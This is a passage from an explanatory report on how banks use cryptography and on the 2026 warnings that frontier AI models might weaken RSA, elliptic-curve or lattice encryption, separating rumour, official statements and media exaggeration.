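# Can AI break the encryption that protects banks? The warnings of 2026 and the evidence for them

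## How banks use encryption, and what breaking it would mean

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to keep messages secret, detect changes to them and prove who sent them. Encryption is the part of cryptography that makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. Every card payment, app login and transfer between banks depends on it. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat encryption or forge signatures without the key. In 2026 frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time, including those their makers have not released) began to produce new results in cryptanalysis, and central bankers, US security agencies, AI companies and computer scientists warned of what might follow for banks. The risk to a bank depends on which cryptographic tools it uses, where it uses them and what would have to fail.

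Banks use two kinds of cryptography, symmetric and public-key. In a symmetric cipher, both sides hold the same secret key. The standard one, AES (Advanced Encryption Standard), is fast enough for large volumes of data, but the two sides first need a safe way to share the key. Public-key cryptography solves this by giving each party a pair of keys, one published and one private, so that two parties who have never shared a secret can agree on one over an open line. The holder of a private key can also make a digital signature, a value that nobody else can produce and that anyone can check with the published key. The main kinds of public-key cryptography in use are RSA (named after its inventors, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) and elliptic curves. Public-key operations are slow, so financial systems use them to set up the channel and establish identities, then use a symmetric cipher to carry the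 data, as *Quantum-readiness for the financial system* (Auer, Dodson and colleagues, 2025) explains.

### One payment, from phone to settlement

Suppose a customer in the euro area opens a banking app to pay a bill. The phone's operating system has already verified the developer's signature on the app's code, when the app was installed, and it does so again at every update. Bank servers also check signatures to keep unauthorised programs from running. Auer and colleagues point out that an attacker who could forge such a signature could attach it to malicious code.

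The app now connects to the bank's server through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current version. The connection begins with key agreement. The phone generates a private number and sends the server a public value computed from it, and the server does the same in return. Each then combines its own private number with the other's public value to get the same secret. An eavesdropper who saw only the public values cannot feasibly work out that secret.

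The phone now shares a secret with another computer, but it can't yet be sure that computer belongs to the bank. The server therefore sends a certificate, a statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank. A certificate authority, an organisation whose key the phone already trusts, has signed the certificate. The server also signs a record of the exchange with the matching private key, which an impostor with only a copy of the certificate could not do. Finally, each side sends a keyed checksum to confirm that both hold the same secret and that nobody has altered the messages on the way.

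From here on, a symmetric cipher encrypts the data, including the customer's password, the payee's account number and the payment amount. The cipher is usually AES in a mode that also detects tampering. TLS normally authenticates only the server, so the bank has to verify the customer's identity by other means inside the encrypted channel.

The 2026 edition of the standard forbids both sides from reusing their key-agreement values in a new connection. Someone who steals the server's long-term private key can therefore impersonate the bank from then on, but can't read traffic recorded earlier. Someone who has those recordings could read them by learning to solve the mathematical problem that the key agreement relies on. Security agencies call collecting encrypted traffic for this purpose "harvest now, decrypt later".

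The customer's bank must then pay the payee's bank. Banks settle what they owe one another in accounts at the central bank, often after a clearing system has processed many customers' payments together. *Project Leap* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, traces a message through T2, the euro area's system for large payments. The sender's computer writes the message and has it signed by a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores private keys and does the signing itself, so the key never has to leave it. The signature, which currently uses RSA, goes into the message's header. A network provider such as Swift wraps the message, adds its own signature and forwards it to T2's gateway, where software verifies the sender's signature. If verification fails, the message comes back with an error code; otherwise it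 goes on to T2, which checks its content and the validity of the certificate before settling the payment.

A card payment in a shop would have relied more on symmetric keys. EMVCo (2025), the body responsible for the chip card specifications, distinguishes remote authentication by the bank from local authentication by the terminal. For the remote check, the card takes an unpredictable number from the terminal and computes a short code using AES or the older Triple DES, with a secret key that it shares with the issuing bank. For the local check, the card uses an RSA or elliptic-curve private key, so the terminal can verify the card without holding a secret key. Michael Ward, who chairs EMVCo's security working group, gives transit gates as the standard example of local authentication, because they may have no live connection and must let passengers through quickly. Most payments use the remote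 check, and breaking RSA alone would not let anyone forge its codes.

In cash machines, the security of symmetric encryption can depend on public-key encryption. A machine encrypts the customer's PIN before sending it, and *Post Quantum PCI Use Cases* (2025), from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's group for sharing information on cyber threats, finds that most machines and shop terminals still do this with Triple DES, a symmetric cipher. The PIN key changes often, for example every day or every 2,000 transactions, and in many systems it is sent encrypted under a longer-lived master key. Technicians can load the master key by hand over a cable, but this is expensive and increasingly rare. With remote key loading, the machine and the bank's system instead exchange certificates, typically with 2,048-bit RSA keys, and use them to send the master key over the network. Unless another layer such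 as TLS also protected the connection, an attacker who recorded that exchange and could break RSA would get the master key and eventually the PINs, without finding any weakness in the symmetric cipher.

Banks around the world follow standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft revision of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) gives the general rule that the weakest algorithm and key size in use determine the strength of the whole system.

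### What the tools rest on

Multiplying two large primes is easy, but factoring the product to recover them is hard, and RSA relies on that difficulty. A small example uses the primes 53 and 61, whose product is 3,233. The key's owner publishes 3,233 and an exponent, say 17, and keeps another exponent, 2,753, private. To sign a number, the owner raises it to the power 2,753 and keeps the remainder after division by 3,233. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 17 and dividing by 3,233 again, which leaves the original number as the remainder. The private exponent can be calculated easily from the primes (17 × 2,753 leaves remainder 1 on division by 52 × 60), so anyone who factors 3,233 can sign as the owner. In a 2,048-bit RSA key, the product has 617 decimal digits.

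Elliptic-curve methods rely on the discrete logarithm problem. On a suitable curve, there is a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a public point G to itself k times gives a point written kG, which a computer can find in a few hundred steps even when k has 256 bits. The discrete logarithm problem is to recover k from kG, and nobody knows a comparably fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. The key agreement in TLS can use this difference. The phone sends aG and the server sends bG, keeping a and b secret. Each can then compute abG, but an eavesdropper would first have to find a or b.

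AES does not depend on a single problem of this sort. With a 128-bit key, it puts each 128-bit block of data through ten rounds of substitution, shuffling and mixing with key material. Cryptanalysts trust it because they have looked for a shortcut to breaking it for more than two decades and found none that matters in practice.

No one has proved that a fast attack on any of the three is impossible. The evidence for their security is that people have tried to break them and failed. AI might find an attack that people have missed, but its arrival alone doesn't show that one exists.

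### Security level

Cryptographers express the strength of a method as a security level, measured in bits. A level of n bits means that the best known attack needs about 2^n operations. The 2020 edition of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* compares methods with a symmetric cipher that has no shortcut attacks, meaning that an attacker can do no better than try every key.

AES-128 has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tested 10^18 keys per second would need 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to try them all, or about 10^13 years, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. That rate is generous, because an exascale supercomputer performs about 10^18 arithmetic operations per second and testing a key takes many operations. On average, the attacker would find the right key halfway through, which would still take nearly 400 times the age of the universe.

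The table sets the levels that NIST estimates for common key sizes beside the time that 2^n steps would take at the same rate.

| Security level | Symmetric cipher | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | Time at 10^18 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits or less | Triple DES with two keys | 1,024 bits | 160–223 bits | two weeks at most |
| 112 bits | Triple DES with three keys | 2,048 bits | 224–255 bits | 160 million years |
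| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256–383 bits | 10^13 years |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits or more | 4 × 10^51 years |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a step in factoring differs from a guess at an AES key and may need far more memory. The levels also don't account for how a system uses its keys. Two-key Triple DES, in the top row, is still common in chip cards. Ward argues that deriving fresh session keys in those cards makes the other conjectured attacks on it negligible.

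Security levels can also fall, because the figures for RSA and elliptic curves are based on the best attacks known today. A better algorithm would lower them immediately, even if the keys stayed the same. In its draft, NIST acknowledges that such advances, and the prospect of quantum computers, have "brought into question the use of a single number". For newer methods, it instead uses five categories, each of which compares an attack with a specific task, such as searching for an AES-128 key.

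### How the cost of an attack grows

Theorists also classify attacks by how fast their running time grows as the key gets longer. If n is the key size in bits, a polynomial running time stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^3. In a quasi-polynomial running time, the exponent grows with the logarithm of n. An exponential running time doubles every time the key grows by some fixed number of bits, and a subexponential one, in the usual sense, lies between quasi-polynomial and exponential.

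| Class | Example | n = 256 | n = 4,096 | n = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n^3 | 2^24 | 2^36 | 2^60 |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log₂ n) | 2^64 | 2^144 | 2^400 |
| Subexponential | 2^√n | 2^16 | 2^64 | 2^1,024 |
| Exponential | 2^n | 2^256 | 2^4,096 | 2^1,048,576 |

The time needed to try every AES key grows exponentially with the key's length, as does the time needed for the best known general attack on elliptic curves. RSA can be broken by factoring, and the best published way to factor on an ordinary computer takes subexponential time, which grows more slowly. RSA keys therefore have to lengthen more for the same gain in security. By NIST's figures, going from 128 to 256 bits of security requires an elliptic-curve key twice as long or an RSA key five times as long.

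Growth classes are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as n becomes very large, so they can mislead at ordinary sizes. In the middle rows of the table, the quasi-polynomial attack belongs to the faster class, yet at 4,096 bits it takes 2^144 steps against 2^64 for the subexponential one. The two are equal only at 65,536 bits. Constant factors can have the same effect. An attack that takes 2^100 × n^3 steps is polynomial, but against a 3,072-bit key it would need about 2^135 steps, more than trying every AES-128 key. Conversely, an exponential attack that takes 2^(n/8) steps would break a 256-bit key in 2^32 steps, which a laptop could do in seconds if the steps are simple.

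An asymptotic result may be a good reason to start looking for a replacement for the system it attacks, even if it doesn't threaten any key in use. The usual response to a better attack is a longer key, but this stops working against a polynomial attack. If the attack's running time grows as n^3, where n is the key length, doubling the key length makes the attack only eight times harder, while signing with RSA by ordinary methods also becomes about eight times slower. The first version of an algorithm can also usually be improved. Determining whether the result threatens a bank now requires calculating the computing time and memory the attack would need at the key sizes in use, with the constants included.

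Quantum computers are the standard example. On a large enough one, an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 would factor numbers and find discrete logarithms in polynomial time, which would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The best known general quantum attack on AES only halves the exponent in the number of steps needed to find a key, so longer keys can restore the lost security. Post-quantum cryptography is meant to resist quantum attacks, using public-key methods that run on ordinary computers but rely on problems believed to be hard for quantum computers too. The main US standards, ML-KEM for key agreement and ML-DSA for signatures, use mathematical grids called structured lattices.

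### What people mean by "breaking encryption"

Headlines use "cracked" and "broken" for at least five different kinds of event, with very different consequences. In July, The Hacker News (2026) used "cracked" to describe findings by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in an article that also reported the company's statement that no production software needed to change. In December, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, contrasted the scarier headlines about a new Anthropic algorithm with the result itself, which was theoretical and concerned puzzles designed to withstand quantum computers.

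A practical break is an attack on a deployed system, at the key sizes in use, that someone could afford to run. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, demonstrated one against DES, the cipher on which Triple DES is based. It built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in under three days by trying one key after another. Even an attack that cost ten million dollars per key, far too expensive to use against ordinary customers, might be worth running against a certificate authority.

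Academic attacks are faster than earlier ones in theory but still need too much computation to run. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) describes an attack that would recover an AES-128 key in 2^126.1 operations instead of 2^128. It was the first such attack on all ten rounds, and specialists took it seriously. It makes the search nearly four times faster, reducing the time needed from 10^13 years to about 3 × 10^12. Many would also call an attack academic if it applies only to a weakened version of a cipher, but this report treats that kind separately because it may not extend to the real cipher, even with unlimited computing power.

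Cryptanalysts study weakened versions of a cipher to see how much security margin the full version has left. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) includes one such result, an attack on AES-128 with seven rounds instead of ten. Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption* reports a 200- to 800-fold improvement over the best earlier attack, or about eight to ten bits less work. The attack still needs an impractical number of chosen plaintexts, which are messages the attacker picks and gets the victim to encrypt, and it does not work on the full cipher.

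Encryption software can have flaws even when the mathematics behind it is sound. Heartbleed, a bug that researchers disclosed in 2014 in the widely used OpenSSL library, let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key. Subtler flaws leak a little information about the key each time it is used. Developers fix such flaws by patching the software, without changing the cipher.

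Finally, an attacker may steal a key. Whoever has it can do whatever its owner could, such as read what it encrypted or sign false messages that look valid. A thief with a certificate authority's signing key can issue fraudulent certificates. NIST calls an undetected theft the worst kind. To the victim, a theft can look just like a practical break, but the bank can repair it by revoking the key and making another. After a practical break, a new key would be as weak as the old one, so the bank would have to replace the method itself everywhere it is used, and finding all those places can take years. *Frontier AI Finds Cracks in the Math Behind Bank Security*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, lists some of them: payment terminals, mobile apps, databases, cash machines, hardware security modules and decades-old core systems.

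## What the warnings of 2026 say

### April: Mythos and the bank heads

The first warnings of 2026 about AI and banks were about software flaws, with little about encryption. In April Anthropic said that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave early access to about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could start fixing whatever it found in their systems. Finance ministers, central bankers and regulators then met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*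 reports that Mythos dominated the talks.

Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, a global body of financial regulators, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head, spoke of "immense risks from a cyber security perspective". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, credited Anthropic with acting responsibly but said of the technology, "if it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad". The week before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called together Federal Reserve chair Jay Powell and the heads of some of the largest Wall Street banks to discuss the weaknesses Mythos had revealed.

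Officials in Washington worried most about the model's ability to string several software vulnerabilities together by itself, at a scale no human team could match. Nobody quoted in The Irish Times said the model could break a cipher. The article's closest reference to cryptography is a mention of quantum computing as one of the risks European regulators had already been assessing. Several large US banks were testing Mythos, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". But some of the alarm was second-hand, because many European regulators and banks had not been able to try the model. An executive at one big European bank said it was "too early to know" whether Anthropic's description was true.

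### November: Aaronson's "bombshells"

According to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a web page that tracks the evidence, speculation about AI labs breaking RSA encryption began in October and spread through anonymous posts in November. The labs' mathematical results made the rumour easier to believe. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture called VP≠VNP, which theorists have regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous question in their field. Anthropic had recently proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis too. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who once worked at OpenAI, described both results in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Neither result provides a way to attack a cipher, but if AI could settle those questions within weeks, the failure of human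 cryptanalysts to break RSA was weaker evidence than before that it couldn't be broken.

On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI labs had one or more unpublished "bombshells" in cryptanalysis. *AI Labs Are Sitting on Encryption 'Bombshells,' Top Scientist Warns* (Faisal, 2026) quotes this and reports that he thought a result affecting the security of banks and governments could surface "in as soon as a few months". *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his prediction that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems". Aaronson expressed near-certainty that the unpublished results existed, but only predicted that some would break systems in use. His "as soon as a few months" was an early possible date rather than an estimate of the likely one.

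Aaronson did not name his sources, and America 2.0 notes that he trusted what he had heard but had not seen the work. He did not report that anyone had broken a real key. Within a day, BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) attributed to him the claim that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers, which would undermine RSA altogether. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of such an algorithm at either company. By 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026), he had rejected the rumour that a lab had a practical factoring algorithm.

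According to BigGo Finance, another likely source of the factoring story is a set of six AI-generated mathematics papers from Google Research. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, explained that the papers concern the number field sieve, the best published method of factoring on ordinary computers. The papers remove the unproven assumptions behind earlier estimates of the sieve's running time. They don't make it faster, so the recommended RSA key lengths stay the same.

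*Every call* (2026), Aaronson's post of 27 November, takes the form of a phone call from a fictional financial newsletter. Aaronson wrote that he had "specific information" that the labs would soon release a major theoretical breakthrough, which would not put any deployed system in imminent danger. He had also heard "endless rumors and speculations" about breaks that would pose such a danger, but had nothing specific or actionable about them. He took these rumours seriously because earlier ones about the labs' mathematics had proved correct, and because it would be "astonishing" luck if every protocol in use survived AI mathematicians unscathed.

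Anthropic published the breakthrough he knew about three days later, on the evening of 30 November. The paper describes a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Anthropic said the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". Before it came out, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had seen it in advance, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a text, and publishing one lets a person prove later that they knew the text without revealing it. Michael DeBono recovered the title within a day by using AI models to guess plausible titles and checking them against the hash.

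In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written hours before the release, Aaronson called the attack a huge development that did not yet endanger anyone. It needs a quantum computer, its constants are enormous, and systems that use this kind of lattice encryption apparently also use an older method alongside it. He wrote that he had "no specific information" about whether the labs also held something that did threaten current encryption, only rumours whose "chain of custody" he could not trace.

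Critics thought he should have kept quiet. A *Financial Times* newsletter called his earlier post "very annoying", and Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, called the whole affair irresponsible rumour-mongering. Recht pointed out that the world still uses RSA 32 years after Shor's algorithm, because nobody has a quantum computer able to run that algorithm at a useful size. This is a fair answer to fears about the lattice paper, but it doesn't address the possibility that an AI might find an attack for ordinary computers, which is what would matter to a bank this year.

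### The statements of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic's release, the US government said that AI companies had made further discoveries. The joint statement came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. The agencies, which refer to AI as "Super Intelligence", said that US companies developing it had reported "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". Their "current assessment", made in consultation with those companies, is that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

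On the same day the NSA issued a separate press release, and many reports have treated the two as one document. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, attribute the phrase "some cryptographic systems currently in use" to the joint statement, but it comes from the press release. The release also contains the day's most alarming claim, that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The NSA addressed the release to the owners and suppliers of national security systems, the government's classified and military networks. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reproduces the passage and says it surprised him. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum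 Encryption Threat*, that a warning like this from the NSA was "quite rare".

The joint statement's reassurance rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. The statement would still be true if the threat were immediate but confined to a few valuable targets, because each attack costs millions of dollars, or if it were widespread but some years off. Because the statement says "current", the agencies could also change their assessment later without contradicting it.

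The admission is just as vague. A discovery can "impact the security" of a cipher without bringing anyone close to breaking it. Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI had found a way to reduce the security level of a 256-bit elliptic curve from 128 bits to 100. Cryptographers would consider that a major discovery, but even at 10^18 steps a second, a generous assumption, an attacker would still need about 40,000 years to find one key. If the level had fallen to 80 bits, the same attacker would need two weeks. The agencies' wording fits both cases, and they did not say which algorithms they meant.

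They probably did not mean Anthropic's lattice papers. Matishak and Martin thought this was unclear on the day, but noted that the NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural and left the lattice-based standards in its guidance unchanged. It would be odd to respond to a flaw in lattice encryption by urging everyone to adopt it sooner. Mowshowitz cites a later *Financial Times* report that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from those papers, had prompted the warnings.

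Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare, endorsed the government's guidance that evening. Their statement urged organisations to adopt post-quantum standards as soon as possible. *US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems* (Simons, 2026) notes that the statement did not mention any threat. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, was less guarded. He said, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He would not give details, but he advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. His planning advice doesn't reveal whether either method is weaker, or by how much.

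In a short statement on 3 December, NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after reviewing the research Anthropic had reported. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that the statement seems to cover only the published lattice work, not the private disclosures. He says the people who know what the labs found have promised to keep it secret.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred from the algorithms the NSA told its readers to remove that the undisclosed discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a veteran security writer, added a note to his post saying that a reliable source had told him P-256, a NIST-approved curve widely used on the internet, was "broken". He warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, a former senior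 NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

### How this became "AI has cracked bank encryption"

The warnings escalated in steps to the claim that bank accounts could be cracked, and no single official or researcher was responsible for the whole change. Several of the steps were small enough to pass for ordinary paraphrase.

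Aaronson used the phrase "few months" for how soon a result might surface. The headline on Faisal's article turned this into "Banks May Have Months, Not Years", although the article itself says that the claim is a rumour and that no company has announced it can break modern encryption. A reader also told Aaronson that the *New York Post* had put him on its online front page, "somewhat misquoted".

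The *Guardian* then applied the word "cracked" to the lattice paper. The web address of its 30 November story, linked in Grossman (2026), *Breaking crypto*, has Anthropic about to announce that it "has cracked encryption" designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's own announcement described an algorithm that beats known methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. A reader who had never heard of lattices could easily take the headline to mean the encryption on their phone. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, tried to prevent this misreading the same day as the story, writing that a publishable result, even a "bombshell to the field", is very different from one that breaks operational traffic.

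After 2 December the government's words were exaggerated in the same way. The joint statement says that certain discoveries affect some cryptography. Within a day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) made the claim broader. Its opening sentence reports that the government has said AI is "getting closer to cracking" the encryption on which all of modern life depends. The article's own summary says that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

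The warnings used banks as the obvious example. The joint statement lists financial services among other important industries, between communications and energy, but reporters explaining encryption to general readers focus on online banking. Paoletto, for instance, starts with bank logins and passwords. Simons asked in a headline, "Did AI crack the encryption systems used by banks, infrastructure, and everything else?", and answered near the end that AI had found "a flaw or potential flaw". Global News' title, *If AI cracks encryption*, is conditional, but readers skimming a feed may well miss the "if".

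On 4 December Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, claimed on social media that there was a proof of P=BQP. If that were true, ordinary computers could do in polynomial time whatever quantum computers can, including running Shor's attack on RSA. The claim was a hoax, and Mark Chen of OpenAI denied it. That day Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell below $50,000 in a slide that Bloomberg blamed on encryption fears. Lefkowitz (2026), in *Don’t Panic!*, links to the Bloomberg report among the week's other signs of alarm and tells readers they don't need to worry.

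Some outlets corrected the story quickly. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the news "a big deal, but not the end of the world" and told users to keep their software up to date. Money Talks News' *Can AI Crack Your Bank's Encryption?* (2026) answered no and said that AI-assisted phone scams were the greater danger to savers. That is right about everything that has been made public, but a personal finance site has no more information than its readers about discoveries that have not been.

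### Second accounts and cash

During the same week, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, suggested that everyone in the UK consider opening a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". "I personally do have two bank accounts," he told the *Guardian*, in remarks that Slashdot's *Britons Should Open Two Bank Accounts In Case of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) reproduces.

The advice to open a second bank account was about access to money, not encryption. The News International's *UK banking warning* (2026) explains that a second account would give people access to cash if a cyber incident hit their bank. Woollacott's *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* (2026) likewise describes disruption that could leave millions unable to get at their money. The advice is sensible for an outage at one bank, but it would do little against a break in public-key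 cryptography, since two banks would very likely depend on the same few algorithms.

The suggestion to keep cash came from the press, in Claer Barrett's Straits Times column *Does the AI panic mean it's time to stash cash* (2026). Barrett, who also has cyberattacks in mind, argues that even people with spare accounts need something to fall back on if the digital banking system itself fails. It is unclear whether any bank regulator has endorsed either suggestion, and Narayan is a member of the government who does not supervise banks.

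### Four claims

The warnings contain four different claims, which are easy to mistake for one if you read only the headlines. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for another.

**Claim A: bank encryption is already broken.** This would require a practical break, and none of the officials, companies or cryptographers named above has reported one. Schneier's report about P-256 comes closest, but his caveat about the word "broken" means the attack may be impractical to run. America 2.0 will treat a break of RSA as confirmed only when someone breaks real-size keys and others can repeat the result. That is a reasonable test for a public claim, but a spy agency or criminal group with a working attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

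**Claim B is that undisclosed discoveries weaken some deployed encryption.** The sources for this claim are much better, because three US agencies assert it in writing and Prince says his company was told about it. Only a small group of people can check what the discoveries are. Others dispute which algorithms are affected and whether those algorithms lose a few bits of security or most of it.

**Claim C is that a practical break could come within months or a few years.** Aaronson's post is the best-known source for this. The agencies gave no date. They asked for a faster move to new encryption, but that would make sense even if a break were a decade away, because replacing old systems takes years and adversaries are already storing traffic to read later. C could be true even if the discoveries behind B are minor, because a later model might find something better.

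**Claim D: AI will breach banks without breaking encryption.** Bailey, Katz and Lagarde worried about this in April, as did Narayan in December. An attacker who gets into a bank's servers through a software flaw can read customers' data after the bank has decrypted it, or send payments that the bank's hardware will sign. Longer keys and post-quantum algorithms would not stop either attack.

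## The view that a mathematical break may be near

People can hold claim C, that a practical break could come within months or a few years, without knowing what the labs have found. Their argument starts from the fact that nobody has proved that factoring, discrete logarithms or the lattice problems are hard. Cryptographers trust these problems because experts have looked for fast solutions for decades and failed. But AI has now solved several other problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and outsiders can't use the companies' strongest models. On this view, the experts' failure is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

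The AI Frontiers guest essay *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (9 September 2026) makes this case at length. It gives no date for a break and argues only that "we shouldn't discount this possibility". A forecast of "months" needs additional support, such as Aaronson's report that the labs hold unpublished results.

### Problems that nobody has proved hard

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise, and theorists who work with lattices state it in their papers. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026) relies on two assumptions about learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. ML-KEM uses a structured version of this problem. One assumption is that no algorithm solves learning with errors in 2^o(n) time, where n is the number of unknowns and o(n) means anything that grows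 more slowly than n.

Problems that looked hard have turned out to be easy before. Shor's algorithm made factoring easy for quantum computers, and in 2013 some discrete-logarithm problems became easy for ordinary ones. AI Frontiers adds two cases from post-quantum cryptography. SIKE, a method of key agreement, had passed NIST's early tests when researchers found in 2022 that an ordinary PC could break it in an hour. McEliece, an encryption scheme from the 1970s, had survived nearly 50 years of attacks. In August 2026 researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on it, and preliminary estimates put the computation it needs below the thresholds NIST had set.

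SIKE was only about a decade old, so its failure is weak evidence about RSA. McEliece is a better comparison because it is about as old as RSA. But NIST's lowest threshold is the amount of computation needed to search for an AES-128 key, so an attack can require much less than that and still need far more computation than anyone could carry out.

The essay suggests that these failures may have a common cause. Any mathematical structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret in public may also be clean enough to let an eavesdropper work it out. The idea goes back to the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might live in, depending on which problems are hard. In the first three, Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland, modern cryptography is impossible. Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. They are enough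 for symmetric encryption and digital signatures. Only Cryptomania also lets strangers agree on a secret over an open line.

Our world looks like Cryptomania, where public-key encryption is possible, but one new algorithm for each of a handful of problems could show that it is Minicrypt, where only symmetric encryption is. Most theorists doubt that we live in any of the first three worlds, where even symmetric encryption fails, because there are so many ways to scramble data that it would be surprising if every one had a shortcut. The essay quotes Schneier, who calls symmetric ciphers "so much nonlinear muddle, so easy to make more complex". Public-key methods need much more structure, and few are available.

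Banks would cope better in Minicrypt than messaging apps would, because a chip card already shares a secret key with the bank that issued it. AI Frontiers proposes something similar for the whole internet, in which a trusted intermediary hands out keys in physical form, as phone companies do with SIM cards, and uses them to help strangers communicate securely. The intermediary could read everyone's messages, and a government could order it to, so the proposal would split the role among, say, five providers in different countries and require three of them to cooperate on each key. Digital signatures would still be possible, but banks would have to replace the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures they use today with ones that need only one-way functions.

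### How much human failure is worth

By the time the essay appeared, AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Anthropic had also begun to use AI to attack cryptographic schemes, with results on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a seven-round version of AES. Much of this work came from models the public could not use. The cryptographer Green (2026) noted in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the model behind the HAWK and AES attacks was still unreleased. The OpenAI model that solved Navier–Stokes was also unreleased.

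Sceptics answer that people with strong incentives to break RSA have been trying for half a century. AI Frontiers replies that fewer people have been trying than this suggests. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers, and perhaps only a few hundred on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. AI models may be less clever than the best researchers, but they can work through every tedious lead. The count omits mathematicians at the NSA and similar agencies. Their failures would be reassuring, but they rarely publish, so outsiders don't know about them.

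How much this matters depends on how likely people were to find an attack if one existed. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a fast attack on RSA exists. If researchers had a 90% chance of finding an existing attack by now, their failure lowers the probability that there is one to 9%. If they had only a 50% chance of finding it, the probability is still 33%. AI's successes are a reason to move the estimate of researchers' chances from 90% towards 50%, though nobody knows the true probabilities. For Claim C to hold, AI would also have to find the attack soon, and the attack would have to require little enough computation to be practical at the key sizes in use.

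The essay's author thinks AI has a real chance of showing that every public-key method is breakable. Even without such a result, public-key encryption could become unusable in practice if AI broke individual methods faster than new ones came into general use, which NIST estimates has historically taken 10 to 20 years. The author also expects a government would try to keep such a discovery secret, and might swear the lab that made it to silence.

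AI Frontiers says that some kinds of evidence should raise concern, such as AI models discovering efficient algorithms for problems that people had assumed were hard. Three possible cases of this appeared within seven weeks.

### Problems that turned out easier than believed

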